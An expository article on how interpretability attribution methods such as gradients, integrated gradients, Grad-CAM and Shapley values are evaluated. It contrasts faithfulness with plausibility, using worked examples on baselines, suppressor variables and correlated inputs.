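# What a model does and what people expect it to do: how interpretability methods are judged

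## How an attribution map explains a classifier's decision

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "goldfinch". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with numerical settings called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network correctly labels a large set of example photographs. Nobody writes down the rules the network uses to tell a goldfinch from a canary, and reading its millions of weights does not reveal them. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what such a model is doing. One of its most common tools is the attribution method, which scores each part of an input by its importance to the model's output. The scores, displayed as an image, form an attribution map, also known as a saliency map or heatmap.

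In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) drew attribution maps for Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet collection and is right more than 80% of the time. They chose four photographs that the network labels correctly and with high confidence. The map for "goldfinch" highlights the green background. The map for "killer whale" does not highlight the black parts, which make up most of the animal.

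These maps could mean that the network recognises goldfinches partly by foliage and killer whales by their white patches, or that it uses the whole animal in both cases and the method misrepresents this. The maps alone cannot show which explanation is right, so it helps to know how the method calculates the scores.

### Class scores and gradients

For an image $x$, the network computes a number $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$. This is the class score, and the network's answer is the class with the highest one. A last step called softmax usually turns the scores into probabilities,

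$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}},$$

but many attribution methods work with the score from before that step. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the reason while generating artificial images to match a class: the probability of "goldfinch" can go up merely because the scores of other classes go down, whereas the score itself concerns goldfinches only.

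The same paper contains the simplest attribution map for a deep network. Suppose the classifier were linear, so that $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The size of each weight in $w$ would then show how much the corresponding pixel matters. A real network is far from linear, but very close to any one image a linear function approximates it well, and the slope of that function is the gradient of the score:

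$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Each entry of this gradient map is the rate at which the class score changes when one pixel changes slightly. A colour pixel has three entries (red, green and blue), and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. Computing the map takes one pass of backpropagation, which training also uses to trace an output back through the layers. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object, and used the maps to find objects in photographs.

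But a slope measures a particular kind of importance, perhaps not the kind people expect. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, which is useful to someone deciding where to put the next dollar. If the person invests \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second, the predicted capital is \$115,000, of which \$105,000 comes from the first. (The paper mistakenly gives the second investment's share as \$1,000, but its own total requires \$10,000.) Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions, a method known as gradient × input. It ranks the two investments in the opposite order from the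 gradient alone, though both rankings are correct.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Multiplying by the input does not help when the gradient is zero to begin with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this happens with a network of one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, and all of it is due to $x$, because there is no other input and the output would be 0 at $x = 0$. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so its gradient there is 0, and so is gradient × input. This is called saturation, which means that a feature has already had its full effect, so a slight change to it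 makes no difference.

Sturmfels and colleagues recorded a network's output for the correct class as they faded a photograph in from black. The output rose while the image was still dim, but was barely changing by the time the image reached its normal brightness.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, gets round this by adding up the gradients over the whole fade. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input meant to stand for the absence of any evidence. The score for feature $i$ is then

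$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image. The integral is the average slope for that feature along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The integral is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is $2 \times ½ = 1$, whereas the plain gradient gave 0.

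That 1 equals $f(2) - f(0)$. In general, the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. This property can be used to check the computation, because software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and they advise using more if the scores do not add up to the difference in outputs.

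Completeness fixes the total credit but allows many ways to divide it among the features. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley–Shubik, an older method from economics, switches the features on one at a time, averages over the possible orders, and gives ½ to each. Both sets of attributions add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference between the two methods somewhat subjective.

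### The baseline and the missing whale

The first factor in the formula, $x_i - x'_i$, explains why the black parts of the killer whale get no attribution. The usual baseline for photographs is a black image, with every pixel value at 0. A black pixel on the whale has the same value, so the factor is 0 and the pixel's attribution is 0, however much the network depends on it. Any other constant baseline colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example, in which a model that predicts a patient's risk has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of all zeros, a blood sugar reading of 0 would get an attribution of 0, even though it is life-threatening.

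Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline because, they reasoned, it contains no objects and the network's score for it is close to zero, so the attributions describe only the photograph. They conceded that an image of random noise would also work, but remarked that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, which concerns how the map looks.

Other baselines have blind spots too. A blurred copy of the photograph differs little from the original in smooth areas, so those areas tend to score low. A random image will match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many baselines, such as photographs from the training set, reduces the problem but takes more computation and requires choosing which images to include. Later work has not found a neutral option. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) notes that black, white, blurred and random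 baselines often yield inconsistent explanations. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test of integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs, scored with DiffID, a benchmark on which higher is better. With the same network and formula, the method scored 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with an image of the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and ask researchers to report those assumptions along with the map.

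So the absence of the whale's black parts from the map is not evidence that the network ignores them. The goldfinch's background is harder to interpret. Green differs from black, so the first factor is not zero for the background pixels, and a high score means that the gradients summed over the fade were not zero either. The network may well use foliage as a clue. But the steepest gradients tend to come early in the fade, when the picture is almost black, and the network never trained on pictures like that, so its behaviour on them might have little to do with how it handles an ordinary photograph of a goldfinch.

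### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation is one of two further methods that often come up in disputes over attribution maps. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). It alters the backward pass that produces the gradient. In an ordinary pass, the signal travelling back to the pixels stops at every ReLU that was off for this image. Guided backpropagation also stops the signal at any ReLU where it is negative, which removes the contribution of the parts of the network that were pulling the output down. If a signal of −3 arrives at a ReLU that is on, the ordinary pass sends −3 further back and the guided pass sends 0. The resulting pictures are sharp and detailed, but they are no longer gradients of anything the network computes, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge.

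Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. Inside an image network, each convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, and each grid records where in the photograph some pattern turned up. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last of these layers and give every feature map $A^k$ a weight, namely the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of the grid. They then add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero:

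$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

For VGG, a widely used network at the time, the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which software enlarges and overlays on the photograph as a soft blob of colour. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they probably belong to other objects in the picture, and because maps that kept them sometimes spread beyond the target class and were worse at locating it.

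For a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture whether the class was "tiger cat" or "boxer". Grad-CAM marked the cat for one and the dog for the other, but so coarsely that it didn't show which features of the cat mattered to the classification. Multiplying the two pictures pixel by pixel gives Guided Grad-CAM, which shows stripes and pointed ears on the cat only.

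### From scores to a picture

Two researchers who use the same method and baseline can still publish maps that look quite different, because they also have to choose how to turn a list of numbers into an image. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), a paper best known for a way of averaging out specks in gradient maps, describes several of these choices.

A positive attribution score means that a feature raised the output, and a negative score means that it lowered it. Some researchers draw the two in different colours, while others take absolute values and draw only the size. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer gradient maps for ImageNet photographs. They suggested that this is because the sign depends on the surroundings, since a ball has a negative gradient if it is dark on a bright background and a positive one if it is white on a dark background.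 But absolute values also make evidence for a class indistinguishable from evidence against it, which is why Ancona and colleagues left absolute-value maps out of their comparison. For example, when Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, the rims of the lesions came out positive and their interiors negative, and they inferred that the network concentrates on the boundary. With absolute values, both the rims and the interiors would have looked important.

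How a map looks also depends on how its values are converted to brightness. A few pixels typically have far higher gradients than the rest, so if the brightest shade is assigned to the highest gradient, almost everything else turns black. The common remedy is to cap the values at the 99th percentile, which puts about 500 pixels of a 224 × 224 map at full brightness, whatever the differences among them. If each map has its own scale, a map in which every score is tiny looks as bright as one with large scores. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) therefore recommends one common scale for a whole set of maps.

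Multiplying by the input, as gradient × input does, also makes a map look simpler and sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the photograph. A black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none. A black ball on a white background disappears from the map for the same reason as the whale.

Sturmfels and colleagues applied two of these steps to the goldfinch map. They summed the scores over the colour channels, took the absolute value and capped the result at the 99th percentile. Because the absolute value removes the sign, a bright patch of green background in their picture could have raised or lowered the goldfinch score.

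## Faithfulness and plausibility as separate standards

The goldfinch map looks wrong because a person would identify the bird by looking at it, but the map may still describe the network accurately. A map is plausible if it fits what people expect, and faithful if it fits what the network does.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about models that process text, defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Later papers tend to borrow these definitions. An explanation can easily have one quality without the other. For example, a program that learned to justify a model's answers from justifications people wrote will produce sentences that sound like something a person would say, but nothing in its training ties those sentences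 to the model's calculations.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it always leaves something out, and one can always find an input on which it doesn't match the model. For instance, an attribution map gives each pixel one number, so it can't express a rule such as "the beak counts only if the wings are visible". They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or kind of input.

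Defining "true reasoning process" is harder. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and restated it in terms of causes, so that a faithful explanation correctly identifies what caused the output. They then showed that even an explanation that meets this standard can mislead. Some text classifiers have two parts, one that selects a few words of the input and another that reads only those words and chooses the label. Researchers had taken the selected words to be a faithful explanation because the second part sees nothing else. But the first part could choose a label by itself and signal it through its selection, for example by selecting words near the beginning of the text for one label and near the end for another.

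To find out whether the selections could carry such a code, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network on the pattern of selected positions, without the words. For one classifier that sorted news articles into four categories, this network was right 41.4% of the time, against 25% by chance. They note that this does not prove that the classifier uses the code. If it does, the selected words did cause the answer, but a reader will assume that their meaning mattered when only their position did. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "aligned faithfulness" for explanations that identify the causes correctly and that people interpret correctly.

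### Transparency, understandability and trust

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Jacovi and Goldberg found papers that use "trustworthy", "fidelity" or "transparency" for roughly what they call faithfulness. It is clearer to use "transparency" only for models, and to call a model transparent if people can inspect how it turns inputs into outputs. A linear model is the standard example. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, point out that its weights describe it completely but may mean little to someone without the training to read them. The weights are then a faithful explanation, but how plausible they are depends on the reader.

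Designers sometimes call a model transparent because one of its parts looks like an explanation. For example, many language models contain attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the next stage of the calculation. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on that. Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing supposed built-in explanations as strictly as any others.

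Understandability is whether a reader can follow the explanation. Rizzo and colleagues treat it as one part of plausibility, but it is not enough on its own. A reader can understand that bright means important on the goldfinch map and still find the map implausible.

An unfaithful explanation can increase users' trust and even improve their decisions, so neither effect establishes faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text to help people decide whether to accept a model's answer. It highlights random nouns and verbs when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights misrepresent what the model used.

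### Four combinations of model and map

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) illustrates the difference with an imaginary network that recognises baseball bats. Most people would expect it to detect the bat. But if the photographs of bats also tend to show a hitter and a glove, the network could get the label right by detecting them instead. A faithful saliency map would then highlight the hitter and the glove, but most people would think it worse than an unfaithful map that highlights the bat.

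| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses the bat | Highlights the bat and looks right | Highlights something else and looks wrong |
| The network uses the hitter and the glove | Highlights the hitter and the glove and looks wrong | Looks right if it highlights the bat, and wrong if it highlights, say, the grass |

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) sets out the same four combinations and explains why the problem is easy to miss. As long as the network uses the bat, the plausible map is also the faithful one, so people who choose the map that looks right choose correctly. This fails only for networks that reason in unexpected ways, which are the ones people most need explained.

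Wang and Wang also tested a linear model that classifies handwritten digits, for which gradient × input gives each pixel's exact contribution to a class score. They changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it added the same large amount to every digit's score. The model's predictions stayed the same, as did its accuracy of 79.51%, but in every image the pixel with the highest attribution moved from inside a box around the digit to outside it.

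This example is less decisive than it looks, because whether a map is faithful depends on which output it is supposed to explain. If a corner pixel raises all ten scores equally, the map correctly shows that the corner contributes to the score. But the pixel doesn't affect which digit wins, and softmax cancels its effect on the probabilities, so a person who says that the corner has nothing to do with the answer is also right.

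The table also leaves out two complications. First, a network may rely on the glove when there is a hitter in the picture and on the bat when there isn't, which Kim and colleagues call conditional reliance. A map that highlights the bat is then faithful for some photographs and unfaithful for others. Second, a map can be faithful by chance. An edge detector, which traces outlines in a photograph, will highlight the bat whether or not the network uses it, and its map will be correct if the network happens to use the bat. A test of an attribution method therefore has to include networks that rely on different features.

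Of the four combinations, Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about the explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached that prediction. An implausible explanation would at least give the judge a reason to ask questions.

### Why the source of an odd map is hard to find

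Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for a way to test integrated gradients. The argument below combines points they make in several passages.

1. To test a map by experiment, researchers either change the pixels it highlights and watch the network's score, or check whether the highlighted pixels lie where people think the evidence is.
2. Changing pixels produces unnatural pictures. The score may fall because the network has never seen anything like them, even if the pixels were unimportant.
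3. People mark the object, but the network may also use its surroundings. Integrated gradients highlighted part of the leaf under a cabbage butterfly, and the leaf may really have helped the network recognise the butterfly.
4. A bad result therefore has three possible causes, which are the altered images, the model and the attribution method, and the result does not show which of them is to blame.
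5. So these experiments cannot establish whether an attribution method works.

Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that they should instead choose a method by axioms, which are mathematical properties that any good method ought to have.

The argument's weak point is its first premise. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed only that, "roughly", the problem affected every empirical test they could think of, so a test they did not think of might avoid it. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, cite the same paper for the stronger claim that it is "impossible" to tell whether an odd map comes from the method or from what the network learned. The argument does not support that claim. The axioms do not settle the question either. Sundararajan and colleagues say that the axioms rule out errors of the method, yet integrated gradients satisfies them all and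 still gives the black parts of the killer whale a score of zero.

In their own paper, Sundararajan and colleagues did trace one odd map to a flaw in the model. They had applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms, which one would not expect from a sensible model. The researchers then looked at how the network was built and found that its design forced any two atoms of the same type, with the same number of bonds of each kind, to contribute identically.

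Knowledge of the model that did not come from the map settled that case. One can learn much less from the design of an image network, but there are other ways to get such knowledge. Kim and colleagues train networks on simple artificial pictures in which they control what predicts the label, so they know what a correct map would highlight. With an ordinary network, one could collect photographs of players without bats and of bats without players. If the network outputs "baseball bat" for the players and not for the bats, it is probably using the players. This test leaves the photographs unaltered, so premise 2 does not apply, but the two sets would have to be similar in other respects, such as the amount of grass.

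Other attempts to remove one source of error introduce another. To avoid showing the network unfamiliar pictures, researchers can delete the highlighted pixels from the training images as well and train a new network on what remains. If accuracy falls, the pixels were informative. But suppose two features carry nearly the same information and the original network used only one. A faithful map highlights that one, the researchers delete it, and the new network does just as well with the other, so the faithful map scores poorly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives this example and connects it to a wider debate over whether attributions should be "true to the model" or "true to the data".

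### Comparing a map with intuition

Most people who judge an attribution map only check whether it highlights the object. Kim and colleagues summed up this practice as "What Looks Good (as Expected) is Correct" in the slides for their 2022 conference presentation.

Sturmfels and colleagues identify two assumptions behind this habit. The first, about the data, is the viewer's own judgment of which part of the picture goes with the label. The second is that an accurate network has learned the same connection, so a good map should show it. Looking at a map therefore tests both whether the network uses the features people expect and whether the map highlights the features the network uses. If the map looks right, both are probably true, but two errors can also cancel out, as when an unfaithful map of the hitter-and-glove network highlights the bat. If the map looks wrong, at least one is false,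 but the viewer can't tell which from the map alone.

Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrated this with a version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that had a small patch added in the top left corner of each image. The brightness of the patch encodes the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images was right more than 99% of the time. They compared two maps. An edge detector with some blurring, which doesn't use the network at all, traced the digit neatly. Expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, highlighted the patch. Most people would prefer the edge detector's map, but removing the patch from the test images showed that the network relied heavily on it.

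Even this check uses altered images, and black is a poor way to represent "no patch" because it is also the code for 0. A stricter test would put the patch for 7 on pictures of 3s. An unfamiliar image might cause many kinds of error, but if the network consistently output 7, the patch would be the only reasonable explanation.

Researchers who work with text judge maps in the same way. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a customer review containing the words "used to be my favorite". The inventors of one attribution method argued that it was better than its rivals because it alone marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. A person would certainly read the phrase that way, but this counts in the method's favour only if the model also treats the words that way.

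### When expectation is evidence

Judging a map by eye can still be useful, because people's expectations can be some evidence of what a network does. If the network has passed tests on many varied photographs and the task is easy, the object itself is often the most reliable clue, and training will tend to favour it. Ju and colleagues add that most attribution methods don't use human annotations, so if a map agrees with the words or regions that people marked, the model's own behaviour is a natural explanation.

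How much a good-looking map shows depends on how often bad maps look good. Let $q$ be the probability, before anyone looks, that the map is faithful, $p$ the probability that the network reasons as people expect, and $r$ the probability that an unfaithful map looks right anyway. If these are independent, and a faithful map looks right exactly when the network reasons as expected, Bayes' rule gives

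$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{looks right}) = \frac{qp}{qp + (1-q)\,r}.$$

This is higher than $q$ only if $p$ is higher than $r$. Suppose $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$. If unfaithful maps are mostly random specks, so that $r = 0.1$, a map that looks right is faithful with probability 0.9. If unfaithful maps usually trace the object, so that $r = 0.9$, the probability stays at 0.5.

$r$ is known to be high in some cases. The edge detector is one, and Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some attribution methods resemble it because their maps depend on neither the model nor its training data. The way people take photographs also raises $r$. Sturmfels and colleagues covered a box around the centre of each map's highlighted area and found that maps from attribution methods did only slightly better than random noise. They suspect this is because the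 object is usually in the middle of the picture, where the centre of a random map also falls.

People can also easily overestimate $p$. A network can have high test accuracy without having learned the right thing because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a shortcut in the training data is often in the test data too. The digits with the coloured-in corner are an extreme example. Ju and colleagues found a less artificial one in 2021. They trained BERT, a language model, to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it got 65.7% of them right. When they deleted the questions, leaving only the passages and the answer options, the model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases, and in 68.4% of those it had originally answered correctly. People would expect the question to matter much more, so a faithful map for this model could easily look absurd to them.

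Often $p$ is what people want to find out. A hospital that asks whether its model relies on the lesion or on a mark left by the scanner cannot start by assuming it relies on the lesion. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. That goes too far for a well-tested bat detector, because a map full of random specks is a fair reason to suspect the method. But their advice is sound when the model has made a mistake. If a network labels a canary "goldfinch", it has already departed from what people expect, so their idea of which features identify a goldfinch is a poor guide to what went wrong.

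## Three meanings of what a model should use

An attribution map tends to look wrong when it highlights something the model shouldn't be using. But "what the model should use" has at least three meanings. It can mean the evidence a person would use, such as the bird rather than the branch it sits on. It can mean the inputs that are statistically associated with the label, so that each one carries some information about the label on its own. Or it can mean the inputs that the best possible predictor would use. These inputs can differ even for a faultless model.

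*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical case in which a disease changes the level of some marker in the body. The normal level differs between men and women, although both get the disease equally often. For example, suppose healthy men have a level of 10, healthy women have a level of 14, and the disease adds 4. A patient with a level of 14 is then ill if male and healthy if female. The best predictor has to use the patient's sex, even though nobody could diagnose the disease from sex alone. A clinician who sees "sex" highlighted may wrongly conclude that one sex is more prone to the disease.

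Conversely, a feature can be associated with the disease and used by people without improving the prediction. If the disease causes a cough, coughing is associated with it and most doctors would ask about it, but adding the cough does not improve a predictor that already has the marker and the patient's sex. People also differ in what they would use, since a doctor who knows about the two normal levels would look at sex too.

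A faithful explanation reports something else again, namely what this particular model does use.

### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call an input like sex in this example a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another input. The simplest case has a target $s$ and two inputs,

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d,$$

where $s$ and $d$ are independent. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this example for two channels of a brain recording. The signal of interest is $s$ and the patient's heartbeat is $d$. One channel picks up both, and the other picks up only the heartbeat.

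The predictor $x_1 - x_2$ equals the target $s$ exactly. Yet the covariance of $x_2$ with $s$ is 0, and because $s$ and $d$ are independent, no other statistical test would connect $x_2$ with $s$ either. If $s$ and $d$ both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), the best guess of $s$ from $x_1$ alone is $x_1/2$, which leaves half the variance of $s$ unexplained. Adding $x_2$ explains the other half, so the best predictor needs $x_2$, even though the best guess from $x_2$ alone is always 0.

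The weights of this predictor are 1 and −1, equal in size. Brain researchers commonly took a large classifier weight as a sign that a region was strongly related to the mental task under study, and this example shows why that is a mistake. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the best classifier gives the channel with no information about the class twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, the other channel 0.04, and the weighted combination 0.92. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue. The same weights are fine for someone building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, because the device only needs to decode the signal accurately.

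For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the heartbeat example this gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,\, x_1 - x_2) = \mathrm{Cov}(s + d,\, s) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_2,\, x_1 - x_2) = \mathrm{Cov}(d,\, s) = 0.$$

They call the result an activation pattern. It shows which channels the signal appears in, whereas the weights show how to extract it. The surgeon needs the pattern, but someone who wants to know how the classifier calculates its answer needs the weights.

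### How attribution methods score a suppressor

When $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, the inputs are $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, and the output is 1. The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero both give scores of 3 and −2. The heartbeat channel gets a large negative score, although the heartbeat has nothing to do with the target.

Wilming and colleagues tested a range of attribution methods on artificial images in which they had chosen which pixels were associated with the class and which carried only a distractor. Most of the methods could not distinguish the two kinds of pixel. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) then gave formulas for what each method does on a two-input problem much like the heartbeat example. Gradients and integrated gradients gave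 the suppressor a non-zero score. So did LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input. Researchers often check whether an explanation is faithful by measuring how much worse the predictions get when an input is removed or scrambled. Two procedures of this kind also gave the suppressor importance.

The methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero, including activation patterns, all account for the correlations in the training data. A method that uses only the model cannot do this. The formula $x_1 - x_2$ would be the same if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent and each carried its own information about the target, so the formula alone doesn't show that $x_2$ cancels noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the approach behind activation patterns to non-linear models.

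### Shapley values and correlated inputs

The opposite problem arises when a model ignores an input correlated with one it uses. Shapley values, a popular basis for attribution methods, handle this case in two ways.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, and the Shapley–Shubik method is one version of them. As in that method, the inputs join one at a time, and each input's score is the average change in the output when it joins, taken over all possible orders. Here an input "joins" when its value becomes known, and the output is what one would expect, on average, from the inputs known so far. This requires an assumption about the unknown inputs. The interventional version draws them from their overall distribution, as if they were unrelated to the known ones. The conditional version, which some papers call observational, draws them from cases that match the known values.

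Let the model be $f = x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, and suppose both equal 1. Before either value is known, the expected output is 0. If $x_1$ is revealed first, the expected output rises to 1 and $x_2$ adds nothing. The versions disagree only when $x_2$ is revealed first. The interventional version treats $x_2$ as uninformative about $x_1$, so the expected output stays at 0 until $x_1$ is revealed, and $x_1$ gets all the credit. The conditional version uses the average of $x_1$ among cases with $x_2 = 1$, which is 0.8, so $x_2$ gets 0.8 and $x_1$ gets the remaining 0.2.

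| Order in which the values become known | Interventional credit for $(x_1, x_2)$ | Conditional credit for $(x_1, x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Average | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |

Both answers are calculated correctly. But the conditional version gives 0.4 to an input that doesn't appear in the model's formula, and the split approaches half and half as the correlation approaches 1.

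Critics of the conditional version appeal to an axiom called Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any input that never changes the output. Critics of the interventional version object that it gives the model impossible combinations of inputs, such as the height of a tall man with the weight of a toddler. These combinations make no difference to $f = x_1$, but for a neural network they raise the same problem as altered photographs. The conditional version avoids this problem only if one knows how the inputs depend on each other, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values and When to Use Them* (2023) notes that this dependence is not trivial to estimate.

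*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes the split depend on why the inputs are correlated. It uses the effect of setting $x_2$ to 1 rather than observing that it is 1. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 raises the expected value of $x_1$ to 0.8, and the scores are again (0.6, 0.4). If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or something else causes both, setting $x_2$ doesn't change $x_1$, and the scores are (1, 0). The data alone can't show which case holds, because the correlation is 0.8 in all of them.

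### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on what the explanation is for, because interventional values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data".

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index got no credit under interventional values but some under conditional values, because it is correlated with inputs the model does use. They suggest that if a lender removes a sensitive attribute from a model, conditional values can hint that the model may still rely on it indirectly through correlated inputs, though a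 simple correlation analysis could do the same job.

Their case for interventional values concerns people who have been refused a loan and want to know what to change. They trained a model on loan records to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, and then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with the average value. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was close to inevitable. For a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and average inputs $\mu_i$, the interventional value is

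$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i),$$

which is exactly how much the model's score changes when $x_i$ is replaced by its average. The test therefore confirms that interventional values describe the model. It doesn't show that an applicant who followed the advice would be any more likely to repay the loan.

The case for conditional values comes from cancer biology. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a Lasso, a linear model whose training favours using few inputs. From a group of correlated genes, a Lasso tends to keep a few and drop the rest, and it can easily drop one that affects the response. Conditional values give some credit to the dropped genes, and ranking genes by these values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values.

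But the biologists could also have changed the model. When Chen and colleagues trained an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated inputs, interventional values worked about as well as conditional ones. Training it took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional values took six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model and still use an explanation that describes the model accurately. Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most uses of explanations, "where the goal is to explain the model itself".

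### Whether highlighted inputs must be associated with the target

Conditional values are also less "true to the data" than the label suggests, because they still give the suppressor a score. In the heartbeat example with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, the expected output is 1.5 when only $x_1$ is known, 0 when only the suppressor $x_2$ is known, and 1 when both are. If $x_1$ is added first, it gets 1.5 and $x_2$ gets −0.5. If $x_2$ is added first, it gets 0 and $x_1$ gets 1. Averaged over the two orders, $x_1$ gets 1.25 and $x_2$ gets −0.25.

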